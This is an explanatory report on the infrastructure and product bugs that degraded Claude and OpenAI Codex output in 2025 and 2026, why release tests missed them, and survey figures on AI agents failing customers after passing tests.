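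The stray characters came from a wrong setting on the TPU servers. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code Claude wrote could contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic doesn't report what share of requests this fault or the dropped words affected.

The dropped words had a longer history. The software picks each token at random from the most probable ones, which it finds with an operation called top-k. Anthropic used an approximate version of top-k because it was faster. This version was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but it sometimes dropped the most probable one. For example, if "euros" has a 95% probability of being the next word in a refund message and top-k drops it, the software has to choose from words that had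 a combined probability of only 5%.

Anthropic's engineers had seen the most probable token disappear before, in December 2024. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers to save time. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, not knowing that it had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k.

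That bug appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together). It could also appear or disappear depending on which operations had run before it, or whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on 17 September in a status page entry, *Model output quality* (2025), while the routing fix was still being rolled out to Bedrock.

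### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, then released them to a small group before releasing them widely. It says these tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error can read the error message, correct the program and still pass the task.

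The complaints were also hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

An average over all traffic could hardly have revealed the routing fault in its first weeks. Only 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, so the fault could lower the overall pass rate by at most 0.8 points. That is less than the 1.3-point standard error in the comparison of two versions of the shop's assistant on 500 matched tasks. If Anthropic had sent the same short tasks to each group of servers separately, the other 99.2% of requests would not have diluted the difference.

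A simple check for unexpected scripts is enough to detect the stray characters, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process. An ordinary benchmark was poorly suited to finding the dropped words, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually reproduced the bug with a short program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. Running this comparison over many batch sizes before release might have caught the bug, because it tests the calculation directly and can reveal an error even when Claude recovers from a bad word.

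Anthropic switched to exact top-k and accepted a small loss of speed. It developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

### What counts as a version

Anthropic didn't retrain or replace a model in any of these three cases, so a release gate triggered only by a model change would not have run. For testing purposes, a version has to include the chips, the compiler, the code that picks tokens and the rules that route requests.

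Kübler and colleagues found that running a model on different hardware can change some individual results without lowering accuracy. A team therefore needs a paired test on each platform to tell a fault from ordinary variation.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes similar problems that OpenAI's Codex team found when it investigated complaints that October. Some older hardware did slightly worse on tests, so the team took it out of service. A bug in the code that restricts the model's choice of tokens sometimes made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence. This affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so a trial release with 1,000 sessions would have contained fewer than 2.5 cases on average.

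The team found no single large cause. Part of the trouble came from long conversations, which Codex replaces with summaries. A growing share of sessions included these summaries, and tests confirmed that performance got worse as summaries accumulated. A test using only short, fresh sessions would have missed this.

The team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow more than 10¹⁸ versions of the product, far too many to test. The team also moved all OpenAI employees to the same set-up as its customers, so that staff would experience the same faults.

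A company that rents its model can't see most of these changes, and the model's name stays the same. It could run a small part of its regression suite against the live service every day. A sudden drop in the scores would at least show when something changed, even if the company couldn't find out what.

### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, is the most informative company postmortem of 2026 because it gives some indication of whether the remedies of September 2025 worked. It describes three changes to Anthropic's coding products that made Claude's answers worse.

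On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long reasoning sometimes made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but the company considered the time saved worth the loss and misjudged how much users would mind. Users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

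Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning so that the model can see why it made earlier edits. On 26 March, Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear the older reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper. A bug made the program clear it on every later turn instead. Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and users probably used up their allowances faster.

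Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all failed to catch this bug, which appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no regression. After the complaints, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. A drop of this size is easy to miss in a single run, even of the right test, because an unchanged agent's score can vary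 by as much between runs.

Anthropic's remedies of September 2025 seem to have worked only partly. In 2026, it could immediately confirm that the systems running the models were unaffected, which suggests that it was monitoring them better. But its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described, and it credits users' reports and examples with making the fixes possible. The faults lasted 4 to 34 days before Anthropic began to deploy a fix, which is not clearly shorter than the 8 to 30 days in 2025.

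The earlier remedies focused on the systems that run the model, but the new faults were in the product built around it. A version therefore also includes the default settings, the system prompt and the code that manages the conversation. Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt. It also promises to trial changes that might make Claude less capable for longer, release them gradually, and have more staff use the exact version that customers have.

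Anthropic also had Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the memory bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes contained the bug, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms such reviews produce.

In an outside audit, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first (InfoQ, 2026). Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but doesn't confirm every finding. Tracking how an agent works could give an earlier warning than tracking its pass rate, since an agent that prepares less may still complete the easier tasks.

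### How often products fail after passing tests

Surveys suggest that such failures are common, but the figures vary a good deal. In July 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat (2026) reported that half of the 157 enterprises in a survey had released an agent that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. The site surveyed 140 people in August. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 61% of those whose organisations test before release had seen at least one such failure in the previous 12 months.

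Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, puts the usual range in VentureBeat's surveys at 42% to 52%, below August's 61%. In October, 42% of respondents who test before release said that failures had slipped past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers. If about half of these respondents had a failure that reached customers, their share is roughly 21%, about a third of August's figure. Differences in the questions may explain some of the gap.

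Differences in who answered may also explain some of it. The July and August surveys used separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. In August, 53% of respondents had the final say over their organisation's AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. People whose products had failed may also have been more inclined to respond. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate for companies in general.

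Even an accurate percentage would reveal little about how good the tests are, because the percentage also depends on how often companies release something. A company that makes 50 releases a year, each with a 1.4% chance of a failure that customers notice, has about a 50% chance of at least one such failure. If it had one, the surveys would count it the same as a company whose only release of the year failed.

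Some companies seem to be growing more cautious. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they let some changes go live on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. By August, that had fallen to 56%. In October, respondents who let agents make changes without human review reported far more failures getting past their tests than other respondents did. Human reviewers may be catching faults that automated tests miss, but companies that skip review may also have more failures because they release changes more often.
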